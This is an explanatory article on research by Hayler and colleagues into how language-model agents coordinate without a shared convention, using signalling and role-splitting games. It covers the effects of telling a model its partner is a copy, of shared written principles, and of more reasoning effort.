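| Narrow tunnel | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 |
| Cat and dog | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Shuffled levers | 4.6 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

In the cat-and-dog task, Alice sees one of the two animals and Bob has to guess which it is. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, but they have no agreed code. They gain 10 points if Bob guesses correctly and lose 10 if he doesn't. Alice can also give up 5 points to remove the wall between them, which lets Bob see the animal and leaves them with a guaranteed 5. Either player can stop the game for a smaller reward.

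Some models reasoned that "cat" comes before "dog" and "on" before "off", so a lit bulb should mean a cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which makes an unlit bulb mean a cat. When the two models in a pair use different codes, the guess is wrong every time.

The shuffled levers show that scores can also be higher in cross-play than in self-play. Two players try to pull the same one of five levers over ten rounds, but each sees the levers numbered differently. As with the shuffled pictures, one player has to stay and the other has to switch after a mismatch, but two copies of a program may do the same thing. Claude's programs averaged 2.3 with copies of themselves and 9.2 with other programs by Claude. A low self-play score may therefore mean that the task needs agents to act differently, rather than that the agent is a bad partner.

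Language models that choose each move as they go did better in the tunnel than the programs. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast never failed in 50 games, and copies of GPT-5.2 failed once. The copies could see what happened and adapt, and the prompt told each one which player it was. But both models had high failure rates in seven of the nine tasks. Hayler and colleagues didn't test these agents in the tunnel with partners running other models, because of the cost.

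### Telling a model that its partner is a copy

If a model consistently defaults to the same code, information that its partner is a copy should help. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, consistently used a lit bulb to mean a cat, so its copies interpreted each other's signals correctly in the cat-and-dog task.

Most other models were less consistent. Hayler and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt telling each player that the other was an identical instance of the same model. Without this sentence, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of runs when it played Alice. With it, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5% of runs and otherwise switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not learn from the light which animal it was. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, also removed the wall less often when they saw a dog, falling from more than 95% of the time to about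 half.

The models seem to have become more confident that their partner would understand them while choosing a code that it couldn't. The players in this experiment have to share a code, so the result doesn't show what the same sentence would do in the tunnel. A designer should test each task with and without the information. Sinishaw et al. and Yuan et al. always included it in their main tests, so those tests can't show whether it helped.

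### Shared written principles

Developers could give their agents the same general principles without agreeing on a rule for every task. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short set of principles for avoiding arbitrary conventions. Under these, for instance, an agent should check whether it is relying on a signal that could just as well mean the opposite.

This solved the cat-and-dog task. In a later test with Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, every pairing removed the wall and earned the safe 5 points in all five of its games. Showing the models examples of successful coordination in other tasks worked less well. Across all nine tasks, the principles reduced Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate in six and GPT-5.2's in five.

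But the same principles can prevent agents from splitting roles. They also include a warning against any "role assignment that could be flipped", and in a symmetric anti-coordination game every successful assignment can be flipped. In one task, two agents have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. With the principles, Grok's agents no longer caused collapses, but they often waited for each other, and their failure rate rose from 14% to 30%. The programs written for the narrow tunnel improved only modestly.

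The principles can also stop agents from learning a convention when they have time to learn one. In a ten-round version of the cat-and-dog task, Grok's copies scored 96 out of 100 without the principles, because they could establish a code early. With the principles, they played safe in every round and scored 50.

Hayler and colleagues then had a language model write and revise the principles, keeping versions that improved cross-play on two of the tasks. The result was a much shorter instruction for agents to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations their partner might plausibly have. It worked better than the original principles for Grok 4.1 Fast, but the gains for other models were modest.

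For a task like the tunnel, developers may need to publish an arbitrary rule, such as "the agent moving right goes first". A general warning against arbitrary choices can't replace such a rule. Where there is no rule, the principles should tell agents to choose at random and try again after a clash, as long as a clash does little harm.

### Why more reasoning doesn't reliably help

Hayler and colleagues also varied how much reasoning the models could do before answering. The table shows how often three newer models, playing Alice, removed the wall, which is the best choice with a partner whose code is unknown.

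| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More effort helped all three, but by very different amounts. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. The smaller GPT-5 mini did worse with more effort, and its average score fell from 3.2 at low effort to 0.9 at high.

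Reasoning can't reveal which code a stranger has chosen if nothing in the input depends on that choice. It can lead a model to realise that it shares no code with its partner, which seems to have happened with Claude Opus 5, but it can also produce a persuasive argument for one of two equally good codes. Hayler and colleagues examined the smaller models' reasoning and found that higher effort made the models more likely to imagine a shared convention that didn't exist.

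The same limit applies to copies that must take different jobs, because better reasoning may lead both to the same job.

Shared principles can help a model benefit from extra reasoning. With the written principles, GPT-5 mini's score in the cat-and-dog task rose from 4.5 at low effort to 4.9 at high effort, close to the safe 5. Without them, its score fell as effort increased.
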